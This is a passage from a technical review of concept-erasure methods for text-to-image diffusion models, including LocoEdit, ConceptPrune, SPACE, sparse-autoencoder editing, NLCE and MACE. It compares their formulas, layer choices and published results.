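Many layers can carry a concept even if only a few introduce it. Suppose one cross-attention layer halfway through the U-Net adds Van Gogh's style to the image features in response to his name in the prompt. Every later layer then works on features that already contain the style. Restoring any of those layers from a clean run can bring the style back, so tracing may mark many of them as causal. LocoGen marks only the layer that introduced the style, because changing the text at that one layer is enough to remove it.

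Basu and colleagues describe this as the difference between indirect and direct effects. Tracing measures an indirect effect, which passes from the prompt to the image through a layer's activations. LocoGen measures what they call a direct effect, the change in the image when certain layers receive different text. Their use of "direct" is a little loose, since in mediation analysis a direct effect is normally the part that bypasses the intermediate variable.

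One of the 2023 tracing experiments supports this account. Basu and colleagues replaced the entire text embedding with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. Restoring a single ResNet block in the down path still brought back the object in the caption, so the copied activations must already have contained it. This is not very surprising, because the program copies them at every denoising step, and the latent in a clean run increasingly resembles the finished image.

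If a pair of cross-attention layers controls style, it is less clear why restoring a cross-attention layer so rarely helped. A likely reason is that tracing restored one layer at a time, while all the other cross-attention layers still received corrupted words. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoGen needed two layers to remove most of the style. Restoring both layers at once would test this explanation.

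LocoGen addresses the more useful question for erasure, because editing key and value matrices changes how a layer responds to text but cannot directly alter the features that a ResNet block passes on.

### LocoEdit

LocoEdit is the closed-form edit that accompanies LocoGen. It changes the key and value matrices of the controlling layers so that target prompts produce the keys and values of anchor prompts. For each pair of prompts, it uses only the embedding of the last token of the subject. Basu and colleagues stack these embeddings as the rows of two matrices, $X_{\text{orig}}$ for the targets and $X_{\text{target}}$ for the anchors. (Their "target" is therefore the replacement, which this report calls the anchor.) With $\hat W$ for the original key matrix, the new matrix $W$ minimises

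$$\|X_{\text{orig}} W - X_{\text{target}} \hat W\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - \hat W\|^2$$

The objective for the value matrix has the same form. The embeddings are rows here, so they multiply the weight matrix from the left, whereas in the formulas for UCE and Diff-QuickFix they are columns and multiply it from the right.

The published solution contains two slips. It defines $Y_{\text{orig}} = X_{\text{orig}} W$, which depends on the unknown matrix, but the formula then uses a $Y_{\text{target}}$ that the paper never defines. It also writes $\lambda$ as $\lambda_1$ in one bracket and $\lambda_K$ in the other. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

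$$W = \big(X_{\text{orig}}^\top X_{\text{orig}} + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\big(X_{\text{orig}}^\top Y_{\text{target}} + \lambda \hat W\big), \qquad Y_{\text{target}} = X_{\text{target}}\hat W$$

with the same $\lambda$ in both places. Apart from the notation, this is again UCE without a list of retained concepts. The new element is the choice of layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers with 1,280 channels have 3.9 million key and value weights, about a fifth of the total for all 16 layers and under 0.5% of the U-Net.

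With $\lambda = 0.01$, LocoEdit lowered CLIP scores for styles and objects and raised them for updated facts in all four models in the table of windows above. The drop for style was larger in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney than in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL.

The most important comparison for locate-then-edit methods is between editing only the controlling layers and editing every layer. Basu and colleagues say the localised edit is better, but they support this only with example images. In some of these, updating all layers failed to produce the right object or fact. They give no score, failure count or examples for style. They also don't compare against UCE, the obvious all-layer counterpart.

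The comparison of LocoEdit with other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is more systematic. By CLIP score, LocoEdit was about as good as ESD, Concept Ablation and Diff-QuickFix at removing styles and slightly worse at removing objects. It was better than Diff-QuickFix at updating facts. The paper's explanation for the object result is that LocoEdit alters an object's trademarked features instead of replacing the whole object.

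Another test checked for damage using 320 ordinary prompts that placed everyday objects on a beach or in a forest, city or house. The unedited model's CLIP score was 30.04. After a style edit, it was 29.99 with LocoEdit and 29.61 with Diff-QuickFix. After an object edit, the scores were 29.40 and 29.32. LocoEdit's advantage is therefore small for styles and negligible for objects. The test also provides little evidence about closely related concepts, where collateral damage is usually worst.

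### Concepts whose location varies

In DeepFloyd, the controlling layers that LocoGen found varied with the prompt. Van Gogh's style depended on layers from 12 onwards and Monet's on layers from 16. Knowledge of the US president depended on layers from 12, and knowledge of the British monarch on layers from 6. No single range of layers therefore controlled all styles or all facts. Basu and colleagues did not establish why. DeepFloyd's T5 encoder is one obvious difference from the other four models, but they ran no experiment to isolate its effect.

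LocoEdit then failed even at the layers that LocoGen had found for the prompt, and the edited model generated meaningless images. Basu and colleagues propose that T5's bidirectional attention causes this failure. CLIP's text encoder uses causal attention, in which each token receives information only from the tokens before it, so the last token of "Van Gogh" gathers the encoder's information about the name. In T5, that information also spreads to the words on either side of the name. An edit that redirects only the last token of the subject therefore leaves the concept in the other tokens, but redirecting all tokens could destroy too much else.

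This hypothesis is plausible, but tokens after the subject can attend to it in CLIP too, so the contrast is a matter of degree. The hypothesis is better at explaining why the concept might survive than why the images became meaningless.

Later work on models without a U-Net suggests that variation between concepts is common. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA, which consist of a chain of transformer blocks. They scored each block by how strongly the concept's tokens contribute to the image through attention. For text token $j$ and image position $i$, the contribution is

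$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\|\sum_{h} \text{attn}^h_{i,j}\; v^h_j\, W^h_o\Big\|$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads (parallel attention operations in the same block), $\text{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, $v^h_j$ the token's value vector and $W^h_o$ the output matrix. Averaging over image positions, prompts and random seeds gives one score per block. The $K$ blocks with the highest scores need not be adjacent. To check them, the researchers fed these blocks a neutral prompt, as in LocoGen, and saw whether the concept disappeared.

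In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, replacing the prompt in four of them removed the recognisable style of about 80% of artists. Picasso required six to eight blocks and Van Gogh around 12. In FLUX, the intervention removed copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities from images more readily than it removed animals. A fixed window size for each type of attribute, as LocoGen uses, would therefore cover too few layers for some concepts and too many for others. Zarei and colleagues also included 50 sensitive targets, such as "a naked woman", which the 2023 and 2024 studies had not covered.

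Scoring blocks by their attention contributions takes much less compute than searching over windows, because the same generated images provide a score for every block. It is slightly less accurate. On PixArt-α with $K = 6$, Zarei and colleagues compared the blocks they chose this way with the best of all 28 windows of six neighbouring blocks, including windows that wrap around from the last block to the first. The best window lowered a measure of style similarity by 0.081, and their choice lowered it by 0.070. CLIP score fell by 0.023 and 0.019, respectively.

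### Whether the controlling layer is the best layer to edit

Locate-then-edit methods assume that one should edit a concept at the layer that controls it. The most careful test of this assumption comes from language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the causal tracing effect at several layers. They then used ROME, a rank-one edit to an MLP matrix, to replace the fact with a false one at each of those layers, and compared the two sets of results.

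Tracing was nearly useless for choosing which layer to edit. At layer 6, where users of ROME normally edit GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Over the whole data set, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and four other goals. One goal, making the correct answer less likely without specifying a new one, was close to concept erasure. Averaged over all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance. This left much for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

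Their proposed explanation is that information builds up gradually from layer to layer, so an edit at one layer can override what another contributes. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information, but not where best to intervene. They caution that they tested only short factual prompts in English, two language models and edits to MLPs.

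The GPT-J analysis is a good reason to distrust causal tracing in the U-Net as a guide to editing. In the text encoder, only the edit at the causal layer worked, but this doesn't settle whether tracing predicts where edits will work. Basu and colleagues tried one type of edit and averaged the results over concepts, whereas the GPT-J analysis compared tracing and editing fact by fact. The first layer may also have an advantage unrelated to storage, because an edit at the subject's last token in a later layer comes too late to change the information that attention has already copied from it to the following tokens.

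LocoGen is better justified than tracing because its test closely resembles the edit. If LocoEdit could make the tested layers' keys and values for the target prompt exactly equal to those for the anchor prompt, the edited model would generate the same image as in the LocoGen test. LocoGen therefore shows what a perfect edit to those layers could achieve. The real edit can fall well short of this, as it does on DeepFloyd, because LocoGen replaces the embeddings of all tokens while LocoEdit fits only one token per prompt.

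LocoGen's score also doesn't measure collateral damage or robustness, both of which matter for erasure. It misses collateral damage because the layers receive the neutral text only while the target prompt is running, whereas a weight edit affects every prompt. The window that removes nudity most completely might also be the one that ordinary pictures of people depend on most. It misses robustness because the cross-attention layers outside the window still respond to the target's name as before, and an adversarial prompt might exploit them.

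Zarei and colleagues offer the best evidence for the inference. They applied the Concept Ablation loss to 30 artists in PixArt-α, training either the five highest-scoring blocks or the whole model. After 200 steps, the two versions had removed the target style about equally well. The localised version better preserved other styles and overall image quality, trained 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. PixArt-α has a T5 encoder, as DeepFloyd does, so localised edits can work with T5 when the weights are adjusted by training rather than by a formula that redirects a single token.

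Even this comparison does not show that the location helped, because training five blocks changes far fewer weights than training all 28, and any small edit might do less damage. The decisive control would be to train five low-scoring blocks for the same number of steps. For the U-Net, the equivalent experiment would apply LocoEdit to every possible window and check whether LocoGen's choice gives the best combination of erasure and preservation for each concept.

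## Restricting an edit to chosen weights, features or image regions

A single controlling layer in Stable Diffusion 1.5 can have nearly two million key and value weights, and its output reaches every part of the picture. Some researchers therefore restrict an edit further, to a "region". *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) uses the word for a group of network weights, while *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) uses it for part of the picture, such as one person's face.

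A weight mask selects which weights an edit may change, and an image mask selects which parts of the picture it may affect. A developer can apply a weight mask once and save the edited model. An image mask usually needs extra code that runs during generation, because it has to follow the concept to a different place in each picture.

### Choosing weights by their gradients

A saliency map for an image classifier highlights the pixels that most affect the classifier's output. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, applied the same idea to weights. Let $\ell_f$ be a loss on the data to forget (here, images and prompts of the target concept) and $\theta_o$ the original weights. The mask is

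$$m = \mathbf{1}\big(\,|\nabla_\theta\, \ell_f(\theta_o)| \ge \gamma\,\big)$$

The mask $m$ has one entry for each weight, which is 1 where the gradient is at least as large as the threshold $\gamma$ and 0 elsewhere. Training then finds a change $\Delta\theta$, and the edited weights are $\theta_o + m \odot \Delta\theta$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For a diffusion model, one term of the training loss pulls the noise prediction for the target prompt towards the prediction for a different prompt. A second term applies the ordinary training loss to retained images.

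Fan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the median, so half the weights can change. In a U-Net of 860 million weights this would be 430 million, so the edit is not narrow. The gradient also comes only from the target data. A weight that helps to draw any human body probably has a large gradient on nude images, so the mask would include it.

Some restriction seems to help. Random labelling, the method that SalUn builds on, can change any weight in the model. When Fan and colleagues used it to remove airplanes from a small diffusion model, images of other classes, such as cars and birds, also deteriorated. Ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data left the airplanes in place. Both results are shown in example images, not measurements. On harmful prompts for Stable Diffusion, SalUn reportedly erased nearly 100% of the target content and did better than ESD.

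### Pruning weights that respond to the concept

ConceptPrune needs no training and edits far fewer weights. It edits the feed-forward networks, which are small two-layer networks that follow cross-attention in the U-Net's transformer blocks. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 of these networks. In each one, the first matrix and a nonlinearity turn the image features at each position into a vector of hidden activations, and the second matrix, $W$, turns these back into image features. ConceptPrune sets some entries of $W$ to zero.

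To choose them, Chavhan and colleagues adapted Wanda, a method for shrinking language models by removing their least important weights. They ran the model on target prompts ("a cat in Van Gogh style") and on matching reference prompts ("a cat"), starting from the same noise. The importance of the weight that connects hidden unit $j$ to output $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\;\|h_j\|_2$$

where $h_j$ collects the unit's activations over all prompts and image positions. A weight counts as "skilled" if it meets two conditions. Its score on the target prompts must be in the top $k$% of its row, and this score must exceed its score on the reference prompts.

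The second condition is weaker than it looks because both scores contain the factor $|W_{ij}|$, which cancels. The condition therefore tests only whether hidden unit $j$ is more active on the target prompts, by any margin. A unit that is 1% more active for Van Gogh passes, even if it contributes to almost every picture. The comparison still improves on SalUn's mask, which uses no reference data.

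The set of skilled weights differs from one denoising step to the next. Chavhan and colleagues permanently set to zero every weight that is skilled at any of the first few steps. For most concepts, ten of the 50 steps were enough to remove the concept and keep the underlying object, and including more steps can only increase the number of weights removed. The method removes about 0.12% of the model's weights, or roughly a million if that percentage refers to the U-Net's 860 million weights.

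Unlike editing keys and values, pruning the feed-forward networks does not depend on the exact words that introduced the concept, because these networks process image features that already contain it. Chavhan and colleagues report that the pruned models resist several kinds of adversarial attack. The disadvantage is that the weights are zeroed for every prompt.

### Dropping whole neurons

In ConceptPrune, a "neuron" is one weight, but in the LocoGen paper it is one coordinate of a key or value vector. The layers that control style in Stable Diffusion 1.5 have 1,280 such coordinates, and Basu and colleagues tested whether a small number of them was enough to remove an artist's style.

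They computed the keys and values for prompts with the style and for prompts without it, using the last token of the subject. For each coordinate, a z-score measured how far the two groups differed relative to their spread. They ranked the coordinates by absolute z-score and set the top 30, 50 or 100 to zero during image generation. The style faded, and CLIP scores against "style of" plus the artist's name fell.

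Dropping 100 neurons (7.8% of the total) removed more of the style than dropping 50 (3.9%), but the images were worse. Basu and colleagues suggest that some of the dropped neurons also carry other visual attributes. They measured only the loss of style, so the only evidence for the drop in image quality is their description and example images.

The neurons were dropped at run time, but a weight edit could do the same. Each coordinate of the value vector is one row of $W_V$ times the text embedding, so setting that row to zero removes the coordinate permanently. Zeroing 50 rows is a change of rank at most 50. SalUn and ConceptPrune scatter their changes over a matrix, and these changes can have full rank even when they touch only a small fraction of the weights. The identity matrix, for example, is almost entirely zeros but has full rank. A small mask and a low rank are therefore separate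 restrictions. A sparse edit changes few weights but may affect the output for every input, while a low-rank edit has no effect along most input directions.

### Sparse weights are not a sparse edit

SPACE, the method in Novello and Tonello's *Empty SPACE*, adds a sparsity penalty to UCE's objective:

$$J(W) = L_{\text{UCE}}(W) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}|$$

The absolute values prevent a solution in one step, so the method repeats a short calculation 1,000 times. Each round moves $W$ a small step down the gradient of the UCE part, then shrinks every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any weight that would cross zero to zero. In Stable Diffusion XL, 80–90% of the entries in the edited key and value matrices end up as zeros, which reduces their storage from 630 MB to about 188 MB.

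SPACE alters most of the key and value weights in the model because its penalty applies to $W$ rather than to the change $W - W^{\text{old}}$. Each weight that becomes zero has changed by its entire original value. A penalty on $|W - W^{\text{old}}|$ would have favoured changing few weights.

The results fit this reading. After erasing Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion XL, Novello and Tonello measured CLIP accuracy, which indicates how often CLIP still recognises each style (in %):

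| Method | Van Gogh (target) | Monet | Picasso | Watercolour | Hokusai | Warhol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Concept Ablation | 76 | 88 | 82 | 96 | 100 | 92 |
| UCE | 86 | 94 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 96 |
| SPACE | 72 | 88 | 58 | 92 | 100 | 74 |

SPACE erased Van Gogh more thoroughly than UCE, but it degraded Picasso, a style it was meant to retain, even more than Van Gogh. On these numbers Concept Ablation looks better, since it erased almost as much and did much less damage, although Novello and Tonello describe SPACE's result as the best balance of erasure and preservation. The effect on Picasso was also erratic, with accuracy at 92% when SPACE erased both Monet and Van Gogh. The penalty strength $\lambda$ can differ between experiments, which may partly explain this.

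### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, object to all selection by neuron because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so removing it to erase one harms the others. They point out that existing erasure methods often reduce image quality. That loss of quality doesn't prove their explanation, since ESD also does damage without selecting any neurons, but it is consistent with what happened when Basu and colleagues dropped 100 neurons.

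A sparse autoencoder offers a different unit to select. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction in activation space, and $z_j$ is the strength of that feature at one position in the image. Training forces nearly all the $z_j$ to be zero, and in practice many of the features with nonzero $z_j$ correspond to something a person can name.

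In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one dictionary of 10,240 features for four attention blocks of Stable Diffusion XL and all 50 denoising steps. The input $x$ is what a block adds to the image features (its output minus its input), and only 20 features may be active at a time. Small adapters compensate for differences between blocks, and another component for differences between steps. Each block is fairly large, with ten cross-attention layers.

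To find the features for a concept, Lei and Yao use two sets of prompts that differ only in whether the concept is present. With $\mu_j^+(t)$ and $\mu_j^-(t)$ for the mean activation of feature $j$ at step $t$ in each set, the score is

$$S_j = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(\frac{\mu_j^+(t)}{\sum_k \mu_k^+(t)} - \frac{\mu_j^-(t)}{\sum_k \mu_k^-(t)}\right)$$

The method scores each feature by how much its share of all activation increases when the concept is present, averaged over the chosen steps. It discards features that are active more than 90% of the time on ordinary prompts, then keeps the ten highest-scoring features in each block.

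During generation, the program encodes what the block has just added and subtracts the chosen features from the block's output. With $F$ for the ten features,

$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda\,\sigma \sum_{j \in F} g_j\, w_j\, z_j\, d_j$$

Here $\sigma$ restores the block's original scale, $g_j$ falls from 1 for the top-ranked feature to 0.1 for the tenth, and $w_j$ is a step-dependent weight that averages 1. Setting $\lambda = 1$ would roughly cancel the top feature. Lei and Yao use 5 for nudity and 10 for other concepts, so the edit pushes the strongest features well past zero, though a cap limits the size of each change. Where a feature is inactive, $z_j = 0$ and it adds nothing to the edit. This confines the edit to the image regions where the features are active, without an explicit mask. The nudity features were active mostly on exposed parts of the body.

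The dictionary captures only about 60% of the variance in the activations. The program subtracts features from the real output instead of replacing it with a reconstruction, so the other 40% passes through unchanged. This protects image quality, but any part of the concept that the dictionary misses also remains.

On 142 nudity prompts from I2P, NudeNet flagged 59 images from the unedited model and one from SharedSAE. Lei and Yao took the figures for UCE (37) and SPACE (16) from Novello and Tonello's paper instead of rerunning those methods. The counts include bellies, feet and armpits, which made up most of the unedited model's detections. They therefore fall whenever people are more fully dressed or absent from the image.

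### How stable the features are

Features that change with every small variation in the search are a poor basis for an edit. Lei and Yao measured stability with the Jaccard overlap, the number of features that two selections share divided by the number that appear in either, and averaged it over eight concepts. They compared the results with those from separate autoencoders for each block, which other researchers had trained on SDXL-Turbo, a version of the model that can generate an image in one step.

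| What changes | SharedSAE | Separate autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the prompts used | 0.811 | 0.803 |
| Random seed | 0.525 | 0.737 |
| Range of denoising steps | 0.735 | – |

For two lists of ten, an overlap of 0.811 means that about nine features appear in both, and 0.525 means about seven. Changing the prompts therefore replaces only about one of the ten features, while changing the seed replaces about three. The shared dictionary is clearly worse in this respect than the separate ones. One could search with several seeds and keep the features that recur.

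It is also uncertain which block to edit. Xiahou and colleagues found that features for "naked" were strongly active in the second attention block of the last down stage. In preliminary tests for *ESSI*, Baker (2026) found that the same block gave the best features for objects. But Lei and Yao observed that activity related to a concept starts there and moves to the middle and up blocks as denoising proceeds, so an edit confined to one block could miss the later activity.

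The number of features matters too. Most researchers fix it in advance or try several values, but Baker bases it on how well the features locate the concept. A segmentation model outlines the object in generated images, and these outlines label each position as inside or outside the concept. A simple classifier learns to predict these labels from the top $k$ features. Baker chooses the smallest $k$ that gives 95% of the accuracy reached with all features, with an upper limit of 64. The search takes very little compute because it generates no images beyond the initial set.

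This rule may choose too few features for erasure. One reliable sign is enough to detect a concept, but removing it requires suppressing every feature that can produce it. Baker partly allows for this by setting the strength of the edit with a second classifier, trained on the raw activations, which can detect traces of the concept outside the chosen features. He also warns that later blocks and the prompt may bring the concept back.

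### Putting the correction into the weights

Sparse autoencoders normally change activations at run time and leave the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the autoencoder. The autoencoder also slows generation. Xiahou and colleagues measured a 73% increase in time per image on SDXL-Turbo for SAeUron, an earlier method of this type.

Their own method is an exception, because it uses the autoencoder only to prepare training data:

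1. Use pretrained autoencoders to find the block and the features most strongly associated with the target concept.
2. Run the original model on a small set of target prompts and record the block's inputs and outputs at selected steps.
3. Suppress the target features in the recorded outputs and convert the result back into ordinary activations.
4. Train that one block to produce the corrected outputs from the recorded inputs.

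The autoencoder is not needed after training. The loss compares the outputs of one block, so training does not have to rerun the denoising process at each update. Xiahou and colleagues report that this reduced computation by 46% compared with training on the full process. In one-step generation on SDXL-Turbo, the erasure success rate averaged 36 percentage points higher than with the best competing method.

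Training a block to reproduce the autoencoder's feature subtraction seems the most natural way to combine sparse features with locate-then-edit methods, but it loses some of the precision of subtracting the feature at run time. The autoencoder can subtract a feature exactly where it is active, whereas the trained block has to reproduce this behaviour with weights that it also uses for everything else. The update need not be low-rank, although a developer could train LoRA factors on the same data.

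### Turning an attention map into an image mask

The cross-attention weights for one token, laid out on the image grid, show roughly where the image depicts what that word describes. Enlarging this map and applying a threshold produces a mask.

Shi and colleagues use such a mask in Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure (NLCE), which has three stages. The first has no mask. It finds the main directions of the target's token embeddings and builds a matrix $P_F$ that projects onto them, with more weight on the stronger directions. A second matrix, $P_N$, does the same for "neighbours", similar concepts that the edit should preserve. For Elon Musk, the automatic search returned Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, among others. The method passes text embeddings through

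$$P = I - \beta P_F + \gamma P_N P_F$$

before the key and value matrices act on them. The second term removes the target's directions, and the third puts back the part that the neighbours share. Since $P - I = (\gamma P_N - \beta I)P_F$, the rank of the resulting weight change is at most the number of target directions. This stage is therefore a low-rank edit, and it affects the whole picture.

The other two stages clean up what is left. At each denoising step, the U-Net runs once just to produce attention maps. A token counts as "live" if its embedding $x_j$ still has a large component in the target's directions, that is, if $\|P_F x_j\| > \delta_{\text{token}}$. Adding up the attention to live tokens gives a gate on a 32×32 grid:

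$$G(x,y) = \sum_{j\ \text{live}} A(x,y,j)$$

The U-Net then runs again, and the program multiplies the attention to live tokens by $1 - G(x,y)$. In the third stage, the program enlarges the gate to the size of each selected layer and sets the image features to zero wherever the gate exceeds a second threshold, $\delta_{\text{scrub}}$.

The test that best suits this design uses pictures of two celebrities, only one of whom the edit should erase. When erasing Anna Kendrick, NLCE made her unrecognisable in every image and preserved the other person in 94%. UCE also erased her completely but preserved the other person in only 58%. ESD-u preserved the other person in 23%. Edits without a mask clearly change too much here, but the mask may not be essential, since Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the sampler and computes no attention map, preserved the other person in 93%.

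A gate can also open too rarely. GLoCE, an earlier method, applies a low-rank adapter only where its gate detects the target. When Shi and colleagues used it to erase the Chesapeake Bay retriever, the breed was still recognisable in 84% of images, compared with 16% for NLCE. MACE, which has no such gate, removed the breed completely, but accuracy on other breeds fell to 43%, versus 79% with NLCE.

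The nearest thing to a direct test of mask size is an experiment with 400 prompts that were likely to produce nudity. Raising $\delta_{\text{token}}$ makes fewer tokens live and so weakens the gate. The table gives the number of NudeNet detections, with the CLIP score on ordinary captions in brackets:

| Neighbour weight $\gamma$ | $\delta_{\text{token}} = 12$ | $\delta_{\text{token}} = 14$ | $\delta_{\text{token}} = 15$ |
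|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 (29.40) | 87 (29.58) | 92 (29.64) |
| 0.5 | 67 (29.48) | 70 (29.58) | 79 (29.67) |
| 1 | 73 (29.43) | 75 (29.39) | 76 (29.46) |

Detections rise along every row as the gate weakens, by 18% in the middle row. The CLIP score improves only slightly, so for nudity the wider gate looks like the better choice. The experiment varies which words open the gate but not how much of the picture the mask covers, which also depends on $\delta_{\text{scrub}}$. Shi and colleagues recommend a lower $\gamma$ for stronger erasure, but in the table $\gamma = 0$ gave the most detections at every threshold.

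Image masks have weaknesses that a better threshold cannot fix. The gate depends on the words in the prompt, so text that suggests the target without resembling it may not open the gate. An artistic style has no particular location, so Shi and colleagues left styles out when they tested the stages separately. After they erased Van Gogh's style, GPT-5 still identified it in 55% of images, down from 95%.

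Running the U-Net twice per step also slows NLCE, which takes 5.0 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 for UCE. A user who has the original weights can skip the procedure entirely. MACE and Receler use image masks only during training, so neither computes one during image generation. MACE then merges its changes into the weights, while Receler keeps them in small add-on modules that a user can detach.

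## Low-rank edits applied layer by layer

A low-rank weight change restricts an edit to certain text embeddings, whereas a mask restricts it to certain weights or image regions. This holds whether the low-rank change is learned through training, as with LoRA, or computed from a formula, as with UCE and LocoEdit.

### Why closed-form edits have low rank

LocoEdit's notation is convenient here. Each embedding is a row vector, and a layer with weight matrix $W$ turns an embedding $y$ into the key or value $yW$. With $W'$ for the edited matrix, the weight change worked out earlier for UCE, which redirects one target embedding $x$ to an anchor embedding $x'$, becomes

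$$W' - W = \frac{x^\top (x' - x)\,W}{\lambda + |x|^2}$$

The numerator is a column vector times a row vector, so the change has rank one. For $N$ targets, stack the target embeddings as the rows of $X$ and the anchors as the rows of $X'$. The change is then

$$W' - W = \underbrace{X^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}}_{N\ \text{columns}}\;\underbrace{(X' - X)W}_{N\ \text{rows}}$$

which has rank at most $N$. This is already a product of two thin matrices, the same form that LoRA trains.

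A small example shows what a low-rank edit does and doesn't preserve. Let $x = (1, 0)$, $x' = (0, 1)$, $\lambda = 1$ and $W = I$, so the unedited layer leaves embeddings unchanged. The edited matrix has rows $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$.

| Embedding | Output before | Output after | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |
| Neighbour | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.4, 1.0) | 0.57 |
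| Anchor | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The neighbour moves 80% as far as the target because its dot product with the target is 0.8. Changing $\lambda$ scales both movements equally, so the ratio stays the same. At $\lambda = 0$, for example, the target moves all the way to $(0, 1)$ and the neighbour moves to $(0, 1.4)$, which is still 80% of the target's distance. Making an edit low-rank therefore does not by itself prevent collateral damage to embeddings that overlap with the target.

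The formula also has a consequence for the choice of layers. It can be rewritten as

$$W' = \left(I + \frac{x^\top(x' - x)}{\lambda + |x|^2}\right)W$$

and the bracket does not contain $W$. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, all 16 cross-attention layers receive the same text embeddings. Editing every key and value matrix with the same $\lambda$ is therefore equivalent to multiplying the embeddings by one fixed matrix and leaving the U-Net alone. Editing the U-Net offers something more only if the edit differs between layers. LocoEdit does this in the simplest way, by editing some layers and skipping the rest.

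### Erasing the concept from the surrounding words

In a real prompt, tokens other than the target's own also carry the concept, because the text encoder mixes information between tokens. The words around "puppy", for example, can also contain information about the puppy. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt token, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy.

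MACE, short for mass concept erasure, therefore uses one step for the surrounding words and another for the target's own words. Both change key and value matrices. The first is a closed-form edit. Let $e_i^f$ be the embedding of a word that appears in a prompt with the target, and $e_i^g$ the embedding of the same word after the anchor has replaced the target. With embeddings as columns again, the new matrix $W'$ minimises

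$$\sum_{i}\|W' e_i^f - W e_i^g\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{j}\|W' e_j^p - W e_j^p\|^2$$

The embeddings $e_j^p$ come from MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday photographs, and from any concepts the user wants to retain. The objective has no term for the target's words, because redirecting "Bill Clinton" directly could also affect other people named Bill.

MS-COCO captions mention cats and airplanes, so using them would protect objects that some of the tests were meant to erase. For objects, Lu and colleagues replaced the second sum with $\|W' - W\|^2$, which turns this step into the $N$-embedding formula derived above. They set $\lambda_1$ separately for each object, from 0.1 for trucks to 1,000 for airplanes, cats and ships. This range is so wide that a user erasing a new object can't simply copy an old setting.

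The second step trains a LoRA for each target, on the reasoning that a visible object must receive strong attention in the part of the image that it occupies:

1. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates eight images of the target. Grounded-SAM, a tool that outlines whatever a text describes, produces a mask $M$ for each.
2. The program adds noise to an image up to step $t$ and runs the partly edited model on it. This gives an attention map $A^i_{t,l}$ for each token $i$ of the target phrase and each layer $l$.
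3. Training adjusts the LoRA factors to minimise $\sum_{i}\sum_{l}\|A^i_{t,l}\odot M\|^2$, which reduces attention to the target's words inside the mask.

Every LoRA has rank one, and 50 updates are enough for most concepts (120 for nudity). The loss does not specify what should replace the target. Only the closed-form step uses an anchor, such as "a person" for a celebrity or "a person wearing clothes" for nudity.

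The choice of timestep $t$ matters when concepts share words. In the early, noisy steps the model generates a rough face that could belong to anyone, and the identity becomes clear only later. Lu and colleagues therefore train mostly on less noisy images, with $t$ between about 200 and 400 out of 1,000. They aim to stop the model from generating Bill Clinton without disturbing the early steps it also uses to generate Bill Murray.

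They also compared training the keys, the values or both, in an experiment that erased 100 celebrities and retained 100 others. A face-recognition program measured how often each group was still recognisable:

| Trained matrices | Updates | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 50 | 12.7% | 80.5% |
| Values | 50 | 0.8% | 38.7% |
| Values | 5 | 12.7% | 80.5% |
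| Both | 50 | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Five updates to the values had as much effect as 50 updates to the keys, but 50 updates to the values destroyed most of the retained faces. A layer computes its attention map from keys and queries, so its values can affect the loss only by changing the image features that reach later layers. Training may therefore have to distort those features considerably before attention falls, which would explain the extra damage.

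### Combining edits for many concepts

One hundred targets give one hundred LoRAs. The obvious way to combine them is a weighted sum of their weight changes, but each change then also acts on the other targets' names and on retained ones. Lu and colleagues instead solve for a single matrix that imitates each LoRA on its own target. If $E_i$ holds the embeddings of target $i$ and $\Delta W_i$ is its LoRA, the final matrix $W^*$ minimises

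$$\sum_{i}\sum_{e \in E_i}\|W^* e - (W' + \Delta W_i)\,e\|^2 + \lambda_2\sum_{j}\|W^* e_j^p - W e_j^p\|^2$$

The paper's explanation and its list of symbols are inconsistent about which embeddings belong in the first sum. This version follows the explanation. The second sum compares $W^*$ with the original matrix $W$, so it can also repair some of the damage from the closed-form step.

Further results from the 100-celebrity experiment show how much each part contributes:

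| Version | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Closed-form step only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| LoRAs added, weighted sum, all steps equally likely | 0.1% | 32.2% |
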